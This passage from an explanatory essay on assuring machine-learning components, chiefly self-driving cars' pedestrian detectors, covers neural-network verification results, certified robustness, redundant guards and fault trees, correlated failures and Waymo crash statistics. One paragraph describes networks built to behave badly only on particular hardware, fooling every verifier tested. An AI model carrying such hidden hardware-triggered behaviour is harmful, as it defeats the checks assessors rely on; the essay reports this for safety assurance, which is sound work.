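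Better tools track how each result depends on the original inputs. If the limits are still too wide, the tools split the problem into smaller cases and repeat the analysis. The number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the network. The problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, a common type, so no known method avoids this growth in the worst case.

Researchers compare their tools in an annual competition. Eight teams took part in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The next year's report, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, ranks 13 tools. These are the best results on four of the 2026 problem sets:

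| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Property | Proved | Refuted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu turn advice | 13,000 | 5 | The advice obeys a stated rule | 139 | 47 | 186 |
| Aircraft taxiing, with generated images | 203,000 | 4 | The steering output stays close to a simple formula | 59 | 1 | 60 |
| Distance to a vehicle, with generated images | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | The reported distance is close to the one requested | 8 | 12 | 21 |
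| CIFAR-100 image labels | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | Small pixel changes do not alter the label | 127 | 33 | 200 |

Three tools solved every ACAS Xu problem within a limit of about two minutes per problem. When researchers first posed these problems, some took days and some never finished. For a small controller like this, developers can learn things before operation that no amount of testing would show with certainty. But they learn only whether the controller follows the rules they wrote down, and the ten rules for ACAS Xu do not fully describe good advice to a pilot.

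The image problems are harder, although the CIFAR-100 set is somewhat harder than average because it leaves out images that a basic method could already verify. The number of parameters can also be misleading. The largest network in the competition has 138 million, but some of the properties to be verified for it allow only a single pixel to change. In another problem set, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) was cut down to about 70,000 parameters to make it feasible to verify, and it labels only about 60% of its test images correctly.

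The problem most similar to the braking car example uses a simplified version of YOLO, a family of object detectors. The verification tool must prove that at least one of the network's bounding boxes still identifies the same object after small changes to the image. The images measure 52 by 52 pixels, while an image from a two-megapixel camera has about 740 times as many.

Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that one layer of 262,144 neurons with 4,096 inputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone. They divided the weights between two graphics processors, which reduced peak memory by 34 to 39% on wide networks and allowed them to complete a proof for one of the CIFAR-100 networks. In the most thorough type of search, however, most of the memory was used for extra values that the tool keeps for each neuron, and dividing the weights does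 not reduce those.

A proof is also only as reliable as the tool that produced it. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems and gave one incorrect result. The tools in second and third place gave none, but the tool in fourth place solved 2,637 problems and gave 94 incorrect results. Some of these errors would not endanger a pedestrian, because the count includes violations reported without a valid counterexample. But the organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance, so they would miss a false proof if no tool found a counterexample. If one proof in 3,000 were wrong, a safety case that relied on a single proof and had no backup claim could not support a bound much below 3 × 10⁻⁴ before operation. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check, which would reduce this doubt.

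The network in the proof also differs from the one in the car. The proof normally describes exact arithmetic, but the car's computer rounds its results, so the order of operations can change the answer. For example, adding 1 to 2⁵³ and then subtracting 2⁵³ can give 0, while subtracting first gives 1. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detected such differences and behaved badly only on particular equipment. These networks fooled every verifier tested. An honest carmaker would not build such a network, but it would still need evidence that rounding does not undermine its proof. Tools that examine the actual program could supply that evidence, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that they do not scale well to large networks.

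### Why a robust detector can still be wrong

Local robustness says only that the network's answer stays the same near a particular image. To connect this with correct answers, researchers report certified accuracy, which is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a tool can prove that the label is stable. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks that developers had trained specifically to make such proofs easier:

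| Images | Largest change to a pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255 | Correct | Correct and proved stable | Tool ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, wider network | 2 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Dong and colleagues tested classified 91.5% of its test images correctly, so training for provable robustness seems to reduce accuracy on ordinary images. A network with 66% certified accuracy would also fall far short of the 99.99% coverage that Zhao and colleagues' framework requires for a bound of 10⁻⁴, even if every stable image counted as covered.

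The proofs cover only the test images and small changes to them, not the new images the car will meet. If a pedestrian takes one step, thousands of pixels can change by far more than two units, which puts the new image outside the region the tool checked. To conclude that the network will be right and stable on about 66% of new images, the assessor has to treat the 10,000 test images as a random sample of the images the car will meet. The sampling error is then about one percentage point either way. The assessor therefore still needs a large and representative sample, even with a proof about each test image.

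Small changes to individual pixels do not represent what usually goes wrong on a road, such as fog, spray or a half-hidden child. Researchers have begun to verify networks against more realistic changes, including small camera movements. In one set of problems, a network estimates the distance to a vehicle from images generated by a second network, and a verification tool checks whether the estimate is close to the distance used to generate the image. This property is much closer to correct perception. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so somebody must still show that these include everything a real camera could see.

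Bloomfield and Rushby make the same distinction when they write that what matters is accurate perception, which robustness does not guarantee. They also note that a car combines readings from several sensors over time. In Arizona in 2018, an Uber self-driving car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its radar first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the system classified her in turn as a vehicle, as something else and as a bicycle, and never correctly predicted her path. Even if a tool had proved each classification stable under small pixel changes, the system would still have failed to predict her path.

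### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious reply to the argument against learned components is Guaranteed Safe AI, which David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed in 2024. It combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. Nobody has to understand how the network works internally, provided that the proof covers its behaviour. The British research agency ARIA funds similar work through its Safeguarded AI programme.

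Bloomfield and Rushby credit the proposal, unlike the corporate and national frameworks they examined, with recognising part of what safety engineers do. But it explicitly covers only three of the eight steps they count in engineering a critical system: describing the environment, writing the safety requirements and verifying the system against them. It leaves out hazard analysis, checking that the requirements deal with every hazard, and the overall assurance case, which they consider the most important and failure-prone steps. They say the missing steps may be implicit. In 2025 they still called such proposals "speculative".

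An assessor's doubt about the model limits the bound she can claim before operation, however strong the proof. A supporter of the framework can fairly reply that it does not prevent a hazard analysis, and that a written model and specification give reviewers something definite to criticise, but this does not remove the doubt. Nor does the proposal's allowance for weaker versions of each part, which would let developers start with a rough model and a statistical guarantee.

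The approach is more promising for some parts of the car than for others. Physics describes well how a car of known weight slows down on a road of known grip, so a proof about a learned braking controller could rest on a credible model. A proof about the detector would need a model of how every possible pedestrian appears to the camera in every kind of weather. An accurate model of that kind would already contain much of the specification that the detector lacks.

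### What interpretability could add

Interpretability research studies how a trained network produces its answers, for example by identifying groups of neurons that respond to a particular concept. It challenges the second premise, since the network's opacity may turn out to be temporary. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge recent progress in linking concepts to groups of neurons, but consider it well short of the understanding that assurance requires.

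Partial understanding is most useful for finding faults. If researchers discovered that the pedestrian detector relied heavily on the gap between a person's legs, then even with the rest of the network unexplained, a reviewer could write a defeater about people in long coats, whom the detector might miss, and the maker could test that group separately.

Evidence that the detector has no serious faults is much harder to get this way. An explanation of 99% of the detector's decisions would be a remarkable scientific result, but the unexplained 1% would be a hundred times larger than a target of 10⁻⁴. The explanation would also have to be true. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that developers can manipulate one popular kind of explanation, which describes how an input would have to change for the system to decide differently.

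Interpretability might be more useful for deciding whether test evidence from earlier versions still applies. A strict assessor restarts the test count whenever a maker retrains its detector. If researchers could show that the old and new versions recognise pedestrians in the same way, she would have a reason to keep some of the old evidence. She would still need to know how often versions that work in the same way have the same failure rate.

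### Development assurance as evidence

Regulators already accept development assurance as evidence for conventional software. The aviation guidelines DO-178C grade it according to the worst effect that a malfunction could have:

| Software level | Worst effect of a malfunction | Number of objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
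| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

Developers at the higher levels must also have more of the work checked independently and test the program's structure more thoroughly. But level A has only nine more objectives than level C, while the FAA's acceptable frequency for the corresponding failure conditions is 10,000 times lower. Nobody has shown that the added objectives and stricter checking make software 10,000 times more reliable, and DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to any level.

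Bloomfield and Rushby roughly associate failure rates of about 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁶ with the lower levels of established standards, including levels D and C of DO-178C, though they describe these allocations as speculative. The safety integrity levels (SILs) in IEC 61508 have numerical bands, but these are targets. Following the methods recommended for SIL 3 does not by itself show that the software fails no more often than the band permits.

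Meeting several of these objectives shows little about how a neural network behaves. At level C, for example, tests must execute every instruction in the program. The program that runs a network mostly repeats the same multiplications and additions with different weights, so a single image may execute nearly all of its instructions. Testing would then be almost complete by that measure, even though it had shown only how the detector handles one image.

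Standards for machine-learning components cover data and training. Developers using AMLAS, a method that researchers at the University of York published in 2021, derive safety requirements for the component, then justify their data, training, verification and deployment. They write part of the safety argument at each stage. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for road vehicles published in December 2024, covers a similar life cycle. In its 2024 guidance on what it calls learning assurance, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define the operating conditions, show that their data represent those conditions, and give a bound on how well the model will perform on new data. EASA followed this with a formal proposal for consultation in November 2025. The aerospace standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE were still drafting a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, in 2025.

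None of these documents links its objectives to a failure rate. EASA's bound on performance comes closest, but a developer who obtains it from test data needs as many tests as for any other statistical claim. Completing the objectives may well make a detector better, but an assessor cannot tell from their completion whether the detector misses one pedestrian in a thousand or one in a million.

Such a link would have to come from a record of earlier components. Aviation has a similar record for conventional software. If airliners of one type flew a billion hours without an accident caused by faulty verification, we could infer with 95% confidence that the rate of such accidents is no higher than about 3 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. We could reasonably expect similar results from similar software by similar developers.

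The aviation record is a poor guide to learned components, and not only because the technique is new. A detector's training images serve partly as its requirements, because developers use them to specify what it should detect. If the images leave out people in wheelchairs, the omission resembles a missing requirement more than a programming mistake. The aviation record is good for programming but much worse for requirements, the stage on which a learned component most depends.

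A record of past successes is feasible for learned components when the required reliability is modest. Littlewood and Strigini's rule requires 18 successes for 95% confidence in the next component. To show, also with 95% confidence, that each of 18 detectors has a probability of failure on demand no higher than 10⁻⁴, makers would need 540,000 failure-free demands in all. To show a rate no higher than 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for each, they would need 54 billion failure-free hours, which a million cars each driving for an hour a day would take about 148 years to accumulate. The makers would also have to report every detector they developed under the standard, including those they withdrew after a bad trial, because omitting failures would make the record look better than it was.

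## Guards, redundancy and the reliability asked of the machine-learning component

Testing before a car goes on sale cannot show that its detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in ten million. The makers can design the car so that the detector does not have to be that reliable, by adding a guard, a separate and usually simpler component that checks or overrides the detector while the car is running. They can then work out how reliable each part has to be.

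### Dividing the target

Engineers usually divide a system's target among its parts with a fault tree. They put the event they want to prevent at the top and its possible causes underneath. If any one cause is enough, they join the causes with an OR gate and add the probabilities, as in the small safety case for the braking car. If the event needs two causes at once, they use an AND gate and multiply the probability of one cause by the probability of the other given that the first has occurred.

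In the earlier example, a fleet of 100,000 cars with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ had about 520 failures a year. Suppose the maker wants only about one. The target for each car is then 2 × 10⁻⁷, which the maker might divide like this:

| Event | Cause | Probability allowed per demand |
|---|---|---|
| The car does not brake in time | Nothing orders the brakes on, OR the brakes do not respond | 2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Nothing orders the brakes on | The detector misses the pedestrian AND the guard misses her too | 10⁻⁷ |
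| The detector misses the pedestrian | | 10⁻⁴ |
| The guard misses her too | | 10⁻³, given that the detector has missed her |
| The brakes do not respond | | 10⁻⁷ |

Without the guard, the detector would need a pfd of 10⁻⁷. At 100 crossings a day, testing for that would take about 820 years. With the guard, the detector needs a pfd of only 10⁻⁴, which would take 300 days to test. The system's target is still ultra-high, but the ML component's target is now an ordinary one. The guard doesn't reduce the reliability needed from the brakes, because the detector and the guard both depend on them. The maker would have to duplicate the brakes or find some other way to make them very reliable.

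Dong and colleagues prepare for the fault tree with a hazard and operability study, in which analysts ask what would happen if the data passing between components were late, wrong or missing. The analysts link causes and consequences into chains, join the chains with gates, and try different ways of dividing the target among the components until they find a practical one. If the network cannot achieve its share, its developers retrain it or someone improves another part. Dong and colleagues suggest using existing principles to set the figure at the top of the tree, such as the French rule that a new railway system must be at least as safe as comparable existing ones.

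### A guard that may be perfect

The table allows the guard to miss one in a thousand of the pedestrians that the detector has missed. These are likely to be difficult cases, so the guard may miss far more of them than its ordinary failure rate suggests. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, showed how to avoid this problem for guards so simple that they may have no faults.

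The idea came from Sizewell B, where either the computer-based protection system or the simpler hardware system can shut down the reactor. The computer-based system had about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim that it was free of faults, but engineers might have been able to claim that the hardware system's design was perfect. Littlewood and Rushby call a system perfect if it would never suffer a critical failure, however long it operated. An assessor cannot be certain that a system is perfect, but she can give a probability that it is not.

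Let pA be the detector's pfd and pB the probability that the guard is imperfect. The argument has four steps:

1. The system fails on a demand only if the detector and the guard both fail on it.
2. A perfect guard never fails, so a system failure requires the detector to fail and the guard to be imperfect.
3. In the worst case, an imperfect guard fails every time the detector does. The system's pfd is therefore at most the probability that the detector fails and the guard is imperfect.
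4. The guard either has a fault or does not, and this is the same on every demand. If pA is known, learning that the guard has a fault does not change the chance that the detector fails on the next demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied, and the system's pfd is at most pA × pB.

With 10⁻⁴ for the detector and 10⁻³ for the guard, the bound is 10⁻⁷. This bound doesn't require the two to fail independently, because the third step already allows an imperfect guard to fail on every demand on which the detector fails. The fourth step assumes that the detector's failure on a given demand is independent of whether the guard is imperfect, which is a permanent property of the guard's design.

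For equipment that runs continuously, the calculation likewise multiplies the main system's failure rate by the probability that the guard is imperfect. A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and a probability of 10⁻⁴ give 10⁻⁹ per hour, the airliner requirement. According to Littlewood and Rushby, aviation guidelines already suggest a similar arrangement, in which a system needing level A assurance can consist of a level C main channel and a level A monitor.

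The guard's 10⁻³ is harder to support than the detector's 10⁻⁴. The evidence for it is a simple design, a formal specification, proofs and failure-free tests. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but they admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for track records, 10⁻³ would require 998 similar guards, all perfect. A single failure in the guard's final testing would refute the claim of perfection, and the makers would have to replace the guard.

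An assessor does not know pA and pB exactly, and her beliefs about them may be linked. If the detector fails a trial because the developers misunderstood what the car has to do, she will probably trust the guard less too. Littlewood and Rushby therefore set aside a probability C for mistakes that defeat both, which makes the bound

C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

Here PA and PB are her estimates if there is no such mistake. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which resembles a limit in British nuclear guidance on claims about common causes of failure. With 10⁻³ for the main system and 10⁻² for the guard, the result is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. With the braking car's figures it is about 10⁻⁵, a hundred times the product of PA and PB alone. They say this could mean that people should distrust claims of ultra-high reliability, or that a single allowance for every shared doubt is too crude.

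Littlewood and Povyakalo, in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, took another approach, which Littlewood and Rushby summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". An assessor who is 95% confident that the detector's pfd is below 10⁻⁴, and 90% confident that the guard's probability of imperfection is below 10⁻⁴, can be 85% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸. The bound on the chance of failure on the next demand is much weaker because, in the worst case, there is a 5% chance that both claims are badly wrong and the system could fail every time.

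A guard could also have a fault that almost never makes it fail. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues consider such a "quasi-perfect" guard in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*. If the guard fails on at most one demand in a billion, the bound on the system's pfd rises by no more than 10⁻⁹.

### Perception that the guard shares

Multiplying the detector's and guard's failure probabilities accounts only for failures that a perfect guard would prevent. Suppose the detector and the guard use the same camera, and 1% of the detector's failures come from dirt on its lens. The guard receives the same useless image, so it cannot prevent these failures, which have a probability of 1% of 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶. The other 99% contribute about 10⁻⁷, so the system's total failure probability is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶. Improving the guard's program would hardly reduce it.

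To reach 10⁻⁹, the shared fraction and the guard's probability of imperfection would both have to be below 10⁻⁵. Statistical evidence for so small a shared fraction would require about 300,000 detector failures, none of them shared by the guard. At one failure in 10,000 demands, collecting them would take three billion demands, as many as testing the whole system to 10⁻⁹ directly. The maker therefore has to argue from the design that the detector and the guard have nothing important in common.

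Separate sensors remove the problem of a shared dirty lens, but the guard's own sensor can still miss an obstacle. A guard that brakes whenever its radar reports an obstacle may have a perfect program and still miss a child standing beside a metal barrier, because the radar may not get a usable echo. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the match between what a guard measures and the event it is meant to detect varies from one demand to the next, and they treat it as a matter of reliability, not perfection. The bound of 10⁻⁷ is therefore credible for a guard with simple, trustworthy inputs, such as a reactor's temperature and pressure. A guard that has to find pedestrians can fail on some demands even when its program has no faults, and the maker then has to know whether the detector fails on the same demands.

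### Why two learned detectors do not multiply

Suppose the guard is a second neural network, 1% of demands are hard, such as pedestrians in fog, and each network fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on no others. Each network then has a pfd of 10⁻³. Even if the networks fail independently of each other on hard demands, both fail on 1/10 × 1/10, or 1%, of them, so the system's pfd is 1% of 1%, or 10⁻⁴. This is a hundred times higher than the 10⁻⁶ given by multiplying the two pfds, which would be correct only if the failures were independent across all demands.

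Eckhardt and Lee described this effect for conventional software. In their model, every demand x has a difficulty θ(x), which is the chance that a newly developed version of the program would fail on it. The probability that two versions both fail on a random demand is

(mean of θ)² + variance of θ

In the example, the sum is 10⁻⁶ + 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁴. The variance is zero only if all demands are equally difficult, which explains why separately written versions tend to fail on the same inputs.

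Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions that developers produce by different methods, which may find different demands difficult. The joint probability is then

pfdA × pfdB + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same demands. It can also be negative. If a camera failed only in fog and a radar only beside metal barriers, and no pedestrian ever stood beside a barrier in fog, the two would never fail together. Redundant channels can therefore fail together less often than independence would predict, or more often, and an assessor who knows only the two pfds cannot tell which. Even in the two-network example, the second network reduced the pfd tenfold. Littlewood and Rushby also note that Airbus flight controls with diverse software have flown an enormous amount, apparently without a critical failure where designers used diversity.

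Measurements on neural networks fit these models. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes an image classifier trained 60,000 times. It classified one test image correctly in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. It got both right in 21.83% of runs, almost exactly the 21.97% expected if the two results were independent. Retraining therefore produces new random errors, but the first image remains harder than the second. Two of these networks would both get the first image wrong about 41% of the time and the second about 15%.

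*No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) measured how often exactly one network in a pair was right. This happened more often as the networks' training methods diverged, from using a different random starting point to using an entirely different dataset. A carmaker who wants a useful second detector should therefore train it on different data rather than just repeat the training from a new starting point.

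When failures are rare, even a small correlation between them can greatly increase the chance that two classifiers fail together. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses kappa, which compares how often two classifiers are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance, given their accuracy. Kappa is zero if their errors are independent and one if they err on exactly the same inputs. For the two networks that fail together at a rate of 10⁻⁴, kappa is only about 0.1, which looks close to independence even though they fail together a hundred times as often as independent networks would.

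The largest comparisons are of language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 349 models from one collection of test results and 71 from another. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. One pair from different companies, with no publicly stated relationship, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

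In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. This last figure is more relevant to a car that brakes when any of its detectors reports a pedestrian. All 15 models were wrong on the remaining 1.6% of questions, about a sixth of the best model's error rate. If each model had been wrong half the time, with independent errors, all 15 would have been wrong on only 0.003% of questions.

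These models answer exam questions and make far more mistakes than would be acceptable in a pedestrian detector, so the figures do not apply to cars. They are still a reason to require anyone who multiplies the failure rates of two learned detectors to show that the failures are independent. The same caution applies to multiplying the doubts about diverse pieces of evidence.

### Guards that have to perceive

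Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish assured guards, which use no ML, from unassured ones, which depend on it. A drone that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace can have an assured guard, because conventional navigation and guidance systems can determine its position and turn it back. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a guard possible, for instance by giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track. On an ordinary street, the guard has to detect other people and so depends on ML, but designers have several ways to reduce how much ML it needs or how far they must trust it.

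Some checks on a self-driving car's actions use the same picture of the road as the main system. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the check misses her too and will approve driving into her. A guard with its own radar avoids this. It also has an easier task, because it only needs to find an obstacle, not recognise a person or predict where she will walk. Bloomfield and Rushby think it is reasonable to expect such a guard to be more trustworthy, but hard to provide credible assurance of this if the guard uses ML. In their 2025 position paper, they ask for AI-based checkers that are "diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". For a detector with a pfd of 10⁻⁴, demonstrating this by testing would take more than 30,000 failure-free demands on the checker alone, and those tests would still not show how often the two fail together.

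**Out-of-distribution monitors** estimate whether an input differs from the training data, so that the car can slow down when it meets something unfamiliar. If a monitor raises an alarm on 90% of the demands that the detector would fail, and the car can respond safely, the monitor cuts a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than 10% of these failures, testers would need to see it catch 29 real failures without missing any. The detector would produce that many in about 290,000 demands. For a miss rate of 1%, testers would need 299 failures and about three million demands.

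Testers can estimate the monitor's miss rate sooner by showing it images they have chosen as unfamiliar. But the estimate applies only to those images, which is why Kläs and colleagues leave such monitors out of their calculation. Flagging unfamiliar images also does not reliably identify detector failures, because the detector may recognize people in a new style of coat but miss people in fog, even though its training data included fog. If the detector examined ten images a second and the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary images, there would be a false alarm about every ten seconds.

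Some outputs are easier to check than to produce. If an ML component plans a route around a parked van, conventional software can use the physics of steering and braking to check that the car will not hit anything in the system's picture of the road. It cannot check the picture in the same way, because it has no independent information about the road. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a partial check, in which the system predicts what its sensors should report next and investigates any large difference. For example, if a vehicle that the car has been following disappears, another vehicle may be hiding it. This check helps less with a pedestrian whom the detector never reported, since a prediction of an empty road would match the detector's output. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the method to justify only modest confidence.

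A guard is easier to assure if it has to work only in a narrow operational domain, which Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, call a micro-ODD. Their example is automatic emergency braking for "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph". A car could have several guards, each with its own assurance. One might use radar and hard braking in heavy traffic, while another might use longer-range cameras, conventional image processing instead of ML, and gentler speed control on fast roads.

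A selector then has to recognise the current conditions and activate the right guard. Bloomfield and Rushby think this task may be simple enough to assure, even if the selector uses ML. But the selector's mistakes add to the guards' failure rate. If it activated the wrong guard on 1% of the demands that the detector misses, and that guard did not help, the guards would fail ten times as often as the fault tree allows. Conditions that cause the detector to fail, such as fog, may also cause the selector to fail.

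### False alarms

A guard that can brake the car can also brake it for nothing. If either the detector or the guard can apply the brakes, false stops from both add up. Littlewood and Rushby include both kinds of failure in the total risk of a system with a monitor:

c₁ × (M₁ + FA × PB₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + FB₂ × PB₂)

The first half covers missed failures and the second covers false alarms. In each half, c is the cost of a failure, M is the rate of failures from shared parts, and PB is the probability that the monitor is imperfect in that respect. FA is the main system's failure rate, and FB₂ is the rate at which an imperfect monitor would raise false alarms. In the first half, the monitor only has to deal with the main system's rare failures, so a PB₁ of 10⁻³ helps a great deal. An imperfect monitor can raise a false alarm at any time, however, and Littlewood and Rushby say that PB₂ may have to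 be as low as 10⁻⁶ if false alarms are costly, unless testing shows that an imperfect monitor would seldom raise one.

A perfectly programmed monitor can still raise false alarms if it checks for the wrong thing. In 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had reset part of the aircraft's electronics because the data showed a roll rate of more than 40 degrees a second, which its designers had considered implausible. The aircraft was in fact rolling that fast, and the monitor had worked as specified.

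Adding a layer between the main system and the guard can reduce unnecessary interventions. Nuclear plants often have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds, and a shutdown system as the last resort. Bloomfield and Rushby imagine a car whose main system classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency guard would later treat the box as an obstacle and brake hard. A middle layer, which may use ML, could change lanes earlier. The safety case would rely on this layer only to make emergency braking rare enough to be tolerable, which is much easier to support than a claim that the layer prevents collisions.

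### When stopping is not safe

A reactor shutdown system works because the reactor has a safe state, and either channel can put the reactor into it. An aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state. If a monitor switches off a faulty flight computer, another computer has to take over, because losing the function may be dangerous. A monitor therefore suits aircraft mainly where there is a spare system to switch to.

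A car is somewhere between the two. Stopping is usually safe on a quiet street, but hard braking on a fast road can cause a rear-end collision, and a car that stops on a level crossing is in more danger than one that keeps moving. The fault tree for the braking car counts a demand as a success whenever the car stops in time, so it needs another branch for the harm that a correct stop can cause.

Emergency braking also covers only some kinds of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million crashes involving human drivers into 37 categories. They also report tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems had some success against rear-end collisions but none against side collisions at junctions. Supporters of simple guards can reply that the last second before a crash offers few choices, mainly braking or swerving, whatever led up to it. That reduces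 the number of responses to assure, but the guard still has to detect the danger and choose the right response.

### Parts that work and a system that fails

Fault trees usually start from component failures, but accidents can also happen when components meet their requirements and interact badly. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the system gave control to whichever it rated healthier. Both had known faults, but the rules allowed the aircraft to fly with them. The computer in control was giving correct commands, but its fault prevented them from reaching the pumps.

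The aircraft also had an independent monitor for low fuel. The warning computer ignored its alarm unless both control computers had failed, and the system had not registered both as failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably added this condition to prevent false alarms. It removed the redundancy by making the monitor depend on the same flawed test of computer health as the system it was monitoring. Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which could have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight with little risk of a false alarm. They recommend choosing the properties to monitor from the safety case, because the mistake is often in a component's own requirements.

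A guard can create a similar problem in a car. The main system may correctly plan to steer round a pedestrian, while the guard correctly calculates that the car is about to hit her and brakes hard. Hard braking can reduce the grip available for steering, so the car may hit her even though either action alone would have avoided her. To prevent this, the main system has to account for the guard's behaviour, which makes the two less independent.

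Some hazards involve no collision. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis obstructed emergency services. A robotaxi that stops for every pedestrian can still block a fire engine, and a fault tree for failing to brake does not include that hazard.

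## Evidence from operation: automated vehicles

Guards and fault trees can give a carmaker good reasons to expect few accidents, but only driving can show whether that expectation is right. Automated taxis have covered hundreds of millions of miles with nobody at the wheel, which is enough to measure how often they injure people but barely enough to draw any conclusions about deaths.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far automated cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the formula for failure-free tests, showing with 95% confidence that automated cars match this rate would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Showing a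 death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, according to the RAND figure quoted by Zhao and colleagues.

### What the driverless record shows

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

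| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers (expected) | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from an exact Poisson calculation on those counts. This calculation allows for random variation in the number of Waymo crashes but treats the human figures as known without error.

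Waymo had three serious crashes, whereas human drivers would have had about 58. Even the top of the interval, about nine crashes, is less than a sixth of the human figure. However, the small count makes this row sensitive to missing cases. Waymo relies on police reports to classify these crashes and marks a case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. If three unknown cases turned out to be serious, the rate would double but still be far below the human rate.

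The human benchmark is based on state records of police-reported crashes and estimates of the miles people drive. The researchers keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road that Waymo uses, which leaves out freeways, and give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. For injury crashes they also multiply the human figure by almost 1.5, because about 32% of these crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. The other two rows have no such correction, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are. But the benchmark includes drunk and drowsy drivers, so a car that beats it is not necessarily safer than a sober, attentive person.

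Waymo has an interest in the result, so outside checks matter. The peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covers Waymo's first 56.7 million rider-only miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 96% fewer crashes at intersections than the human benchmarks.

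The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) published its own analysis in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed 736 crashes of automated vehicles from several companies and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Chance alone gives that reduction an interval of roughly 59% to 75%, and the researchers' judgement about what people report adds further uncertainty. The rate was 76% lower than the human one in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. For injury crashes the overall reduction was 81%, almost exactly Waymo's own figure. But the two analyses are not fully independent, because both rely on the mileage that Waymo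 chooses to publish.

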